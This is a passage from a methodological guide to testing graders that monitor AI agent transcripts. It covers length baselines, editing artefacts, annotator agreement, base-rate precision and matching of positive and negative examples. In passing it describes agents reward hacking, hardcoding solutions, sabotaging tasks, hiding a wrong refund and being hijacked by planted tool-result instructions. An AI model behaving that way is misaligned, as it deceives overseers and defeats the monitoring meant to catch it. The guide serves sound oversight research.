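|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
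| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The airline agents worked longer before they gave up, so long transcripts were a sign of failure. In the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so treating long transcripts as failures did worse than chance. A team should therefore calculate baselines like this separately for each type of task.

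Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a detector gains over the best baseline that ignores content. They report that their own detector gains 0.147 over transcript length. But the number of steps is a better baseline in the same data, and the detector gains only 0.071 over it, or 0.014 for the airline runs alone. With 64 successes, a gain of 0.014 could easily be noise.

Position can be an even stronger clue when the grader has to name the step where a run went wrong. In three sets of 34 to 110 failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A grader based on GPT-4o did worse than this rule on all three. Most of the agents had stopped early while the goal was still reachable, so no single step had ruined the run. The labelling convention in such cases was to mark the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one. In a fourth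 set, where 15 of 47 failures involved a harmful action, the rule was right only 15% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif also replayed the database changes to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of the 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the labels were closer to the middle of the runs and the rule did little better than chance, so it had mostly been predicting the labelling convention.

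Length can predict the label in natural runs too, so a length baseline that beats chance on a produced set doesn't prove that the production method is at fault. The team should run the same baseline on natural examples and compare. If length gives an AUROC of 0.64 on the natural runs and 0.95 on the produced ones, the production method has probably added a shortcut. If the two figures are similar, the method hasn't made length a stronger clue, but the produced runs could still differ from natural ones in other ways.

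Faults are easier to find in very short produced runs because there is less to read. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that existing tests may overestimate how good graders are, because the tests use short runs and a narrow range of hacks. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues built HackBench from very long research transcripts.

### Traces of editing and the generator's style

Naagarajan and Streif also tested a detector that compares the wording of a run with that of known successful runs. The detector's AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.547 when a local open model replaced GPT-4o. The AUROC of the detector based on internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810 after the same change. So a good score for a text-based detector may hold only for the model that played the customer in the test.

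The same worry applies to TRACE, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every session in its entirety. Its general style shouldn't reveal the label, because it wrote both the sessions with hacks and those without. But all the scores were measured on one model's imitations of coding sessions, and they could differ on real ones.

Editing can also leave traces, such as shorter sentences or a gap in the step numbers, which could reveal the label. METR put the reasoning from every run through the same editor as a precaution, but this may not be enough. The editor presumably left most unprompted runs unchanged, so any traces of rewriting would still appear mainly in the prompted runs.

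A stricter version makes a harmless change to every negative example. In the refund case, an editor could take an honest run, remove a redundant order lookup and renumber the steps. If the grader flags the edited runs more often than the originals, it is reacting to the editing. This check shows whether editing reveals the label, but it can't show that the transcripts look like real ones, because both positive and negative examples now contain edits.

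### Later steps that do not react

An agent chooses each step based on everything in its record so far, so when Kong and colleagues inject an error during a run, the later steps are a response to it. If the error changes a $40 refund to $400, the agent might notice and tell the customer, try to hide the mistake, or carry on without noticing.

If an editor instead changes the amount in the finished record, the agent's later steps are still those it chose after correctly paying $40. The editor can update the amounts in later tool results to match, but not the decisions behind those steps. The edited runs in HackBench have this limitation, and we can't tell from checking them for consistent output whether a real agent would have continued in the same way.

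This can make an example too easy, because a grader may notice that the agent ignores a result it could hardly have overlooked. It can also make an example too hard, because an agent that really cheats may leave more evidence later that the edited run lacks, such as a comment defending the suspicious result.

The inserted act is still unnatural even if the agent continues the run after it. The reasoning before the refund call leads up to a $40 payment, and the agent may later treat the $400 payment as unexpected. It helps to change what the agent reads instead of what it wrote. If the order record contains the wrong amount, for instance, the agent makes the faulty payment itself. But it is relying on the false record, so the example shows a mistake and not misconduct.

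### Asking readers or a classifier to guess the source

A team can mix produced and natural examples and ask people to tell them apart. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes such a test with 12 injected and 12 natural performance defects in software. Reviewers identified the source correctly 47.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper claims only that the injected defects have no readily apparent artefacts. That limited claim seems right, because sets that look alike to reviewers can still differ in their mix of faults or in how hard the faults are to detect.

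A result well above or below 50% suggests that the real and synthetic records differ. *TRACER* (2026), which is unrelated to TRACE, is about helping agents choose tools and uses real and synthetic records of customer-service agents. Three reviewers saw pairs with one of each and were told that a human had written exactly one. They picked the synthetic record in 40 of the 59 pairs they decided (67.8%). A language model did the same in 57.0% of the retail pairs and 68.9% of the telecom pairs.

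The reviewers apparently noticed a difference between the synthetic and real records, but it led them to mistake the synthetic ones for real. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick each about half the time, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that the synthetic records are realistic. They look more human than the real ones, which is still a difference when the records are used to test a grader.

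Realism ratings are weaker evidence than guesses about whether a transcript is real or synthetic. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test made of synthetic agent transcripts, three graduate students each rated the realism of 50 transcripts, and the average was 4.09 out of 5. The users' requests got the lowest marks, probably because simulated users tend to put all the background into one message. The students didn't rate real transcripts for comparison, so it's hard to know whether 4.09 is good. *ATBench* also warns against treating its transcripts as having the same distribution as real ones.

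A classifier trained to tell produced examples from natural ones may find patterns that people overlook, such as the frequency of certain words. The team should give it positive examples from both sources, using the same agent and similar tasks, and test it on tasks that were not in its training data. Otherwise the classifier may only be recognising the task, the agent or the misconduct. An AUROC near 0.5 means that this classifier found no difference, though another one might. A high AUROC shows that the sources differ, but not that the difference affects the grader. This check needs a fair number of natural positive examples, which the team may not have.

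### Comparing the mix and holding back natural examples

Fault types, positions and lengths are easier to compare, and the team can often correct a mismatch. Feng and colleagues discarded some of their injected runs to get sets with mostly early, middle or late errors. Suppose 60% of natural errors fall in the first third of a run, 25% in the middle and 15% in the last, and a team has 100 injected runs for each third. Discarding runs to match the natural mix would leave 100, 42 and 25, or 167 of the 300. Weighting the runs instead would keep all 300. Neither method corrects for features that nobody measured, and a target mix based on only 20 natural errors is rough.

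Testing the finished grader on natural examples that nobody used to develop it comes closest to answering the team's question. The team can use the produced examples to write and revise the grader's instructions.

Suppose the grader catches 194 of 200 produced examples (97%) and 18 of 20 natural ones (90%). The 95% confidence interval for its recall on natural examples runs from 68% to 99%, so the team can't tell whether the produced examples were easier. If it catches only 11 of the 20 natural examples, the produced ones were clearly easier. Even then, the natural examples may not be typical, because somebody had to find them, and the subtlest cases are the most likely to have been missed.

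Comparing graders' scores across existing datasets is a poor way to judge which datasets are more realistic. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking, and graders score lower on MALT and TRACE than on some of the others. But the datasets also differ in labelling rules and formats, so the lower scores don't show that MALT and TRACE are more realistic.

### What produced examples can support

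Teams can't test some graders at all using only natural examples. Before turning to injection, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* searched the histories of well-known open-source systems for natural cases and found 15 fixes of the kind it needed among more than 10,000 code changes. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty finding natural examples of reward hacking. A team that wants its grader to catch a behaviour the first time it happens has to produce examples of it.

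Produced examples also cover faults that a small natural collection lacks, and Kwok and colleagues give this reason for using them. *ParaRecover* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair errors, uses errors from real runs to show how agents naturally fail and adds 14 types of injected error for variety. For its harder cases, it injects further errors into runs that have already gone wrong, because real mistakes can accumulate.

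A produced example is most informative when the grader misses it. If the grader misses a blatant false success, and the transcript is consistent and correctly labelled, the grader has a weakness that the team should fix. Catching a produced example is less informative because the real version might be harder to detect. The team can still report recall for each kind of fault and each production method, for example "the grader caught 96% of injected wrong-amount refunds".

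A grader that leads by a wide margin across several kinds of fault and several methods of producing examples will probably lead on real cases too, although the direct evidence from DataTrace covers only three models at a time. A small lead on one kind of injected fault is only weak evidence that a grader will do better on real cases.

Produced examples alone can't support a single recall figure for real misconduct. The figure isn't a reliable upper limit either, even though produced faults are often easier to detect. In DataTrace, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the real incidents than on the injected faults, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did far worse on the real ones.

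If the negative examples are natural runs, the false positive rate doesn't depend on the produced examples. In Mahmud's comparison, it barely changed when artificial bugs replaced the real ones, because the correct designs were the same. A team with no examples of natural sabotage can therefore report a false positive rate for honest agents doing real work, alongside a recall figure that applies only to agents told to sabotage their tasks.

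## Labelling by people and settling disagreement

Somebody has to read each transcript and decide on its label, whether it comes from ordinary use or from an editor. Readers make mistakes, and they often disagree about long runs. A wrong label can make a good grader look bad, so a team needs a procedure for catching mistakes and a record of how certain each label is.

### Choosing and training the annotators

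Annotators should be able to do the task themselves, or at least recognise when somebody has done it properly. For example, a person who has never handled refunds may not notice that the agent ignored the refund policy.

Labellers also need practice. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of whether graders can find where a long run went wrong, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science first practised on 100 runs. This changed how they searched long histories and noted evidence, but not the definition of a root cause. If the practice batch shows that the definition is unclear, the team should revise the rubric before going on.

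Annotators shouldn't know the grader's verdict or how the team obtained the example. An annotator who knows that an editor inserted a fault will keep reading until they find one, and may give up sooner on a natural run. The set also needs some good runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) mixed ten successful runs in with failed ones and hid the outcomes. Their rubric counts something as a mistake only if it contributes to a wrong result, so a successful run shouldn't have any. The human annotator marked a mistake in one of the ten successful runs, while two of the model graders each marked mistakes in eight of the ten.

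At least two people should label each run independently and write down their reasons before they discuss the run. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which is about agents that operate a computer, every label is recorded with the steps that support it. If a team can't have two people label every run, it can double-label a sample. The paper did this for 30% of the runs of three agents, spread over the task categories, and a third annotator settled the disagreements.

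The sample of runs to recheck has to be random within each category. If people recheck only the runs where the grader and the label differ, every correction brings the label closer to the grader's verdict, and nobody finds the runs where both were wrong.

Taking the majority of three votes is the simplest way to settle a disagreement, and it works well if the errors are random. But in a long transcript, one person may notice a tool error at step 31 that the other two miss, and the majority would produce the wrong label. An adjudicator who reads the labellers' reasons and checks the steps they cite can avoid this. Group discussion can too, although a confident labeller may persuade the others to accept a wrong label. The team should store the original votes next to the final label, whichever method it uses.

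### What the annotators get to see

The test measures the grader's judgement if annotators see exactly what the grader sees, and whether the grader's verdict is true if annotators see more.

Suppose the refund tool returns "accepted", the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the bank rejects the payment an hour later. Only the payment log shows the rejection. Annotators who read only the transcript will pass the run, as will a good grader, but annotators who also have the log will fail it, which makes the grader's verdict a false positive.

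Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose the first option in *MM-ToolSandBox*. Their agents read images sent by a simulated user and call tools in simulated apps, and a model grader decides whether each run succeeded. They drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent configurations. Three experts in building such agents labelled all 100 without seeing any model's verdict. The experts worked from the same instructions, completion criteria and list of database changes as the grader.

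Each pair of experts agreed on 89 or 90 of the 100 runs, which implies that all three agreed on 84 and split two to one on the other 16. The average kappa between pairs, a measure explained below, was 0.78. The majority passed 44 runs.

The main grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority on 86 runs, with a kappa of 0.71. It passed 2 of the 56 runs the majority failed, and it failed 12 of the 44 the majority passed. The experts had no evidence beyond what the grader was shown, so these 14 differences reflect the grader's judgement or, in some cases, perhaps the experts' own errors.

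A very good grader could agree with the majority of three experts more often than two experts agree with each other, because a majority vote is usually more reliable than a single vote. The agreement between experts is therefore not a strict ceiling for the grader, although Ma and colleagues call it a ceiling. On average, each expert sided with the majority in about 95% of runs, but this figure is slightly too high because the expert's own vote helped to form the majority.

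Other teams give their annotators more information than the grader gets. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which deals with finding the critical error in a failed run, annotators had details of the failure from the benchmark, while the models under test had only the transcript and knew only that the run had failed. The extra information should make the labels more accurate, but some of the models' misses may be cases that nobody could have solved from the transcript alone.

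A team can do both by labelling in two stages. Annotators first vote using only what the grader sees, then open the remaining files and vote again. If the first vote matches the grader's verdict and the second doesn't, the grader probably lacked evidence. If both votes contradict the verdict, the grader's judgement is more likely the problem. The second stage adds little work when annotators only need to look up a payment log.

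### Agreement and chance

The share of runs on which two annotators agree can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Here are two invented cases with 100 runs each.

| | Balanced set | Rare positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say positive | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first says positive | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second says positive | 5 | 4 |
| Both say negative | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement | 85% | 92% |
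| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own share of positives but assigned them independently of the other's labels. In the balanced set, the first annotator marks 50 runs positive and the second marks 45. By chance, both would mark 22.5% of runs positive (0.50 × 0.45) and 27.5% negative (0.50 × 0.55), so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

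When positives are rare, each annotator marks 6 runs positive. They would agree on 88.7% of runs by chance (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94), nearly all of them negative. The observed 92% is only slightly higher, so kappa is 0.29.

The low kappa reflects a real problem with the positive labels. When one annotator calls a run positive, the other agrees only 2 times in 6. The negative labels are much more reliable, with the second annotator agreeing 90 times in 94. A team could use this set to estimate a grader's false positive rate, but not to measure how much misconduct it catches.

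Kappa is also very unstable when positives are rare. If one annotator changes a single vote to match the other's positive, kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42. It's best to publish all four counts, because readers can calculate any measure of agreement from them.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a second model grader checked whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly, and one person labelled the same 100 runs. The two agreed on 77 runs, but kappa was only 0.14. The person passed 90 runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed on 90, with a kappa of zero. The model caught 4 of the 10 runs that the person failed. Ma and colleagues point out that the simulated user rarely failed and that removing the runs in which it did left the ranking of agents unchanged. That supports their ranking, but the model still isn't much use for finding runs in which the simulated user behaved implausibly.

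For three or more annotators, papers often report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for agreement expected by chance. None of these measures shows whether the labels are right, because two people who overlook the same tool error still agree.

### Finding the decisive step

People agree fairly well on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two annotators gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. People often agree much less on where a failed run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* compared 310 pairs of labels on 294 runs. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

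Shen and colleagues put both questions to the same two annotators, one person and one model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both read 30 failed runs and the ten successful ones from plain pages showing only the task and the steps. They had to name the first mistake or say there was none. According to the published labels and counts, they agreed on 33 of the 40 runs about whether there was a mistake.

They gave the same answer on 15 of the 30 failed runs, and in 6 of those 15 they agreed that the run contained no mistake. Both named a step in 18 runs, and they chose the same step in 9 of them. The study had only one human annotator, so it can't show how well two people would have agreed.

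Model graders did worse. Three OpenAI models of different generations (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3) graded 57 runs, of which 47 had failed and 10 had succeeded, and all gave the same answer on 3 of them. In the published labels, they never all picked the same step in a failed run. They agreed on one failed run because none of them found a mistake in it.

*CodeTracer* (2026) reports better agreement, with a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step in coding runs, based on a random 15% of runs that two people labelled. Chance matches are rare when there are dozens of steps to choose from, so the two annotators chose the same step in roughly three quarters of these runs. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and each annotator got to know a task well by comparing how different agents had approached it. Their agreement may depend partly on a shared understanding that isn't in the written guidelines,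 so a new annotator might not agree as often.

#### Testing a label by running the agent again

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the marked steps had done any damage. Their agent fixes real bugs in open-source software, and they selected failed runs on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each run, they did the following:

1. Start a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the recorded commands, checking that every result matches the original. About three quarters of the runs passed this check.
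2. Give the agent its own history up to a chosen step and let it continue with the steps it has left.
3. Repeat this at least eight times and use the task's own tests to find the share of continuations that succeed.
4. Do the same from other points in the run and look for the step where that share falls most.

The agent gets more attempts from the same position, but nobody corrects its steps as in the repair search described earlier. If it often succeeds when restarted before a step but rarely when restarted after it, that step caused the failure.

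In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started after step 5, but in none of the 32 started after step 6. At step 6, it had decided that the fault must lie in a different class and searched for that class. The search was harmless, but the agent had committed itself to a wrong diagnosis. Most of the model graders marked step 17, where the agent first stated this diagnosis in full. The human annotator marked step 20, and OpenAI's o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

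This was typical. The researchers could test 95 different steps that the four main model graders had marked. The measured chance of success didn't fall at all at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only 4. The researchers could also test 10 of the human annotator's labels, and found no drop at 5. Many of these tests used only 16 continuations on each side of the step, which is too few to detect a small drop reliably.

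The result doesn't prove that the annotators misread the runs. A step can be a mistake without reducing the agent's chance of success, because the agent would probably have noticed and recovered. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single step was decisive, and the chance of success fell gradually over many steps. Even the re-execution method found the same step again in only 28% of simulated repetitions, though it used about 276 continuations per run. If a run has no decisive step, two careful people can choose different steps without either being wrong.

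Annotators should be allowed to mark a range of steps, or to say that no single step was decisive. A grader that picks any step in the range can then count as correct. Re-running the agent is too expensive for most labelling, but it could settle a few important disputes if the environment is easy to restore. It can't settle disputes about misconduct, because cheating may well raise the agent's chance of passing.

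### Having people check a model's critique

Annotators could save time by checking a model's findings instead of reading every run from scratch. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this on customer-service and data-analysis runs. Their model graders examined each step separately and wrote a short critique whenever they found an error. Three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then sorted each critique into one of three categories.

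| Annotator's verdict on the critique | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spot on | 555 | 49% |
| Right step, poor reasoning | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged | 287 | 25% |

The middle category is valuable because a comparison of flagged steps alone would have counted its 289 critiques as correct, although the model had misunderstood what was wrong. Graders also differed widely, which the table does not show. The annotators rejected 41% of the flags from GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, but only 16% from the same model at high effort.

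All three annotators labelled the first 15 runs, with agreement of about 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha, and then divided up the rest. Labelling took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and about 30 for a data-analysis run. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the critiques saved.

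Part of the saving came from having the annotators read only runs in which a model had flagged something, and assess only the flagged steps. *Counsel* can therefore show how often a grader's flags are justified, but not how many errors the grader missed. The annotators could see what happened later in the run, while the models judged each step from the history up to that point, so some of the rejected flags may have been reasonable given the information the models had.

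The bigger worry is that a critique persuades the person who is supposed to check it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same in both comparisons.

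GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may be time spent answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out this effect, because a model's suggestions can sway all of them in the same direction. In the same experiment, all five workers independently chose 8% of the model's suggested themes when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

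Crowdworkers choosing themes are probably easier to sway than experts checking whether a tool call failed, since the experts can look up the answer. The annotators in *Counsel* rejected a quarter of the critiques, so they weren't approving everything. But nobody labelled the same runs without the critiques, so we don't know how much the critiques influenced the annotators. *TRAJDEBUG* reports how often the final human label matches a model's suggestion, but a high match rate could mean either that the model was right or that people followed it.

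The safest way to produce a reference label is to have annotators vote first, then show them the model's critique and let them vote again. They can still use the critique to catch things they overlooked, and the team can compare the two votes to see how often the critique changed their minds. This loses most of the time that the critique would save. A faster compromise is to have people label a random fifth of the runs without a critique and compare the results with the rest. The critique should never come from the grader that the team is about to test.

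Models can also help annotators find their way around a transcript without judging where the run went wrong. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* used model-written summaries that only described what happened in each part of a run, but they had to base their labels on the original transcript.

### What to do with disputed runs

Before deciding what to do with a disputed run, the adjudicator has to find out why the annotators disagreed. If one of them overlooked an error at step 31, the adjudicator gives the run a firm label and keeps it in the set.

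If the annotators saw the same facts but applied the rule differently, for instance to a refund marked "pending", the problem is an unclear rubric. Several disputes about the same criterion are a strong sign of this. Once the team has clarified the rule, it should also recheck the pending refunds on which the annotators agreed, because they may just have made the same guess.

Some criteria can't be fixed and have to be dropped. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, dropped two of its labels because kappa stayed below 0.3. That figure appears to compare a model grader with people, so it could be low because the grader is weak. For a test set, low agreement between people is a better reason to drop a criterion. If the team instead drops criteria because its grader disagrees with people, it removes the questions that the grader gets wrong.

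The team should remove a run from the test if the evidence that would decide its label no longer exists, for example because nobody saved the final file. It should report how many runs it removed for this reason. Disagreement alone isn't a good reason to remove a run, because disputed runs are often the hardest ones, and a grader will have to grade hard runs in real use.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the vote was split on 16 of the 100 runs, and the grader disagreed with the majority on 14 of the 100. Dropping the split votes would raise the grader's agreement from 86% to 100% if all 14 disagreements were among them, and lower it to 83% if none were. The actual figure could be calculated from the original votes, but not from the published totals.

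Some runs will still be close calls even with a clear rubric and all the evidence available. For these, the team can keep the split as a probability. If two of three annotators passed a run, its label is 0.67, and a grader gets 0.67 of a point for passing it and 0.33 for failing it. With 84 unanimous runs and 16 such splits, a grader that always matched the majority would score about 95 out of 100, so the team should report that maximum next to the grader's score. Three votes give only a rough probability, so it makes sense to collect a few more on runs that could change the result.

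Stored votes also let researchers check whether a ranking of methods depends on which human labels are used. *LongRCA Bench* did this for its 294 runs with more than one label, repeatedly drawing from the existing labels and scoring the competing methods again. The same method came first in all 10,000 draws, even though the annotators had chosen the same step less than half the time.

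## Choosing the mix of positive and negative examples

After settling the labels, the team has to decide which transcripts go into the test set and in what proportions. These choices can greatly change a grader's measured accuracy and precision, even if the grader stays the same.

### Two kinds of balance

A test set can be balanced in its tasks or in its transcripts. Anthropic recommends balancing the tasks, so that some call for a behaviour and others don't. When it tested web search in its Claude app, it wanted the model to avoid unnecessary searches but still research thoroughly when needed. The team wrote questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If every question needed a search, a model that always searched would get full marks, and developers tuning the model to the test could end up with such a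 model. Even with both kinds of question, the team needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

The other kind of balance is having equal numbers of positive and negative transcripts. Neither kind guarantees the other. Suppose an agent answers 50 questions that need a search and 50 that don't, and handles 92 correctly. The tasks are balanced, but a success grader gets 92 positive examples and 8 negative ones. A team could also collect 50 successes and 50 failures using only questions that need a search. A grader that passes every run containing a search might do very well on that set, and then pass every run with a needless search in real use.

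A test set for graders should include both positive and negative examples. If the agent handles refunds, for example, some customers should be entitled to a refund and others not, and for each group there should be runs that the agent handled well and runs that it handled badly.

### What equal numbers can and can't measure

Recall depends only on the positive examples, and the false positive rate only on the negative ones. If 5% of runs contain misconduct, a random sample of 200 has about 10 positives. A grader that catches 9 of 10 has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to almost 100%. With 100 positives, a grader that catches 87 has an interval from 79% to 93%.

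Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider an equal split of positives and negatives ideal for this kind of measurement, but hard to achieve because nobody knows the labels in advance and rare behaviour is expensive to collect. Discarding surplus negatives to balance the set wastes the money spent on labelling them.

One of their examples shows how the mix can decide which grader appears more accurate. Two graders checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, while the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second grader had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. If half the responses had broken a rule, the same error rates would have given the first grader the higher accuracy, 81% against 75%.

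A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives a misleadingly high precision if the behaviour is rare in use. METR reports that the best graders it tested on MALT caught 80 to 90% of positives at a false positive rate of 5%. The table below shows how a grader that catches 87% of positives at the same false positive rate would perform on 10,000 runs.

| Base rate | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
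|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,350 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 870 | 450 | 66% |
| 1% | 87 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 9 | about 500 | 1.7% |

On a balanced test set, 19 of every 20 alarms are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 1 in 58 is.

Base rates that low do occur. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 transcripts that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, or about 0.09%. The audit began with automatic detectors, so it may have missed others. On these transcripts, the grader in the table would raise about 217 false alarms and find three or four of the confirmed cases.

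Published test sets usually have a much higher share of positives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that detect compromised or otherwise anomalous agents. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool result. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

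### Reweighting to an expected base rate

A team doesn't need a realistic mix in its test set to estimate precision in use. It can measure the two error rates on a balanced set and combine them with an expected base rate b:

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of graders that try to predict misconduct by agents, reports precision this way. The same calculation can be done by weighting each transcript, which is more convenient when there are several kinds. A transcript's weight is the share of its kind in use divided by the share of its kind in the test set.

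Suppose a grader catches 87 of 100 positives and flags 5 of 100 negatives, and the team expects a base rate of 2%. Each positive gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each negative gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted correct alarms total 3.48 and the weighted false alarms total 9.8, so the precision is 3.48/13.28, or 26%, compared with 95% on the unweighted set.

This estimate is uncertain. With 5 false alarms in 100 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so precision could be anywhere from 14% to 52% even if the recall is exactly right. The base rate is usually a guess as well, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

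*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares the formula with a measured result for a detector unrelated to agents. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two collections in which 82% and 100% of cases were positive. On a third, with 10.5% positives, its precision fell to 18.3%, and the formula gave 17.7%. Because the calculation used the recall measured on the third collection, the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that recall measured on one set will hold on another, which is the harder problem for produced examples.

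At a base rate of b, the number of correct alarms per false alarm is b/(1 − b) multiplied by TPR/FPR. The first factor is the same for every grader, so the grader with the highest TPR/FPR has the highest precision at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared programs that look for invented citations and found that their ranking by precision hardly changed between base rates of 1% and 5%. At 2%, however, even the best programs were right in only one of every 6 to 10 flags.

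For the grader in the table above, TPR/FPR is 17.4. For half its alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the ratio would have to be 99, which requires a false positive rate below 0.9%. A team needs many negative examples to show that a grader meets this standard.

### How many negatives a team needs

A grader that raises no false alarms on 100 negatives could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 100 independent runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of negatives. (The 3.6% given earlier for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.)

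The last column below shows how low the precision could be at a base rate of 1% if the grader catches 87% of positives.

| Negatives, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% | 23% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

These limits apply only to independent runs that people have reviewed. A thousand negatives from ten tasks provide much less evidence, and a few mislabelled ones can push the measured rate above 0.3%.

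*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an equal split isn't always best when the labels will be used to correct a reported rate. If most runs are negative, an error in the false positive rate affects the corrected rate more than an error in recall does. If the grader from the table is checking runs with a true base rate of 10%, about 85% of the labelled examples should be negative, according to the paper's variance formula. This makes the margin of error about 18% smaller than an equal split of the same number of labels would, if the grader has judged a very large number of unlabelled runs. The paper suggests starting with a pilot of about ten examples of each kind to get rough error rates, then deciding how to divide the rest.

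For rare misconduct, a reasonable plan is to collect as many varied positives as the budget allows and add several hundred reviewed negatives, or a thousand if the grader will be used at a very low base rate. The false-positive and false-negative rates can be measured separately, so unequal numbers are fine as long as raw accuracy and precision aren't reported.

### Matching positives with negatives

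If the positives mostly come from one task or one model, a grader can guess the label without understanding what the agent did. To reduce this problem, the team tries to match each positive with a negative that has the same task, model and format and a similar length. The best match is usually another run of the same task by the same agent or, for an edited example, the unedited original. Format includes whether the agent's reasoning is visible, which was a strong clue to the label in MALT.

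*RH-Detect*, the collection of reward hacking datasets mentioned earlier, pairs 286 positive runs from MALT with 286 clean ones. The positive runs include ones labelled as sabotage, hardcoded solutions, bypassed constraints or ignored instructions. It matches each positive run with a clean run of the same task by the same model if possible, then with one from the same task family, and otherwise with any reviewed normal run.

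Most of these pairs probably don't share a model. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced 988 of MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs but only 65 of its reviewed runs with a labelled behaviour. If *RH-Detect* used only reviewed clean runs, and used each at most once, then at most 91 of the 286 pairs can share a model, 65 with a positive from those two models and 26 with a clean run from another model. A trained grader could therefore still use the model's style as a clue to the label. Reporting how many pairs matched at each level is useful, because a clean run matched at the last level may have little in common with its positive.

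Filtering after matching can also break pairs. *RH-Detect* left transcripts of 32,000 tokens or more out of its main tests. This reduced the 572 MALT runs to 419, of which 46.1% are positive, so it removed about 93 positives and 60 negatives. At least 33 pairs must have lost only their positive member. The positives evidently tended to be longer, so length would have been a clue to the label in the unfiltered set. Applying the length limit before matching would avoid breaking pairs.

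A team can also keep the runs that have no match and compare runs only within groups. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, compares runs with and without reward hacking only when they share a model, task family, dataset size and type of prompt. Even within these groups, a simple count of rows marked "keep" separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.759. A difference that remains after matching may be a side effect of the hacking, in which case a grader can reasonably use it. So a team shouldn't match on anything that the behaviour itself changes. In the refund example, a false success may have one fewer tool call because the agent never made the refund, and the missing call is evidence that the success is false.

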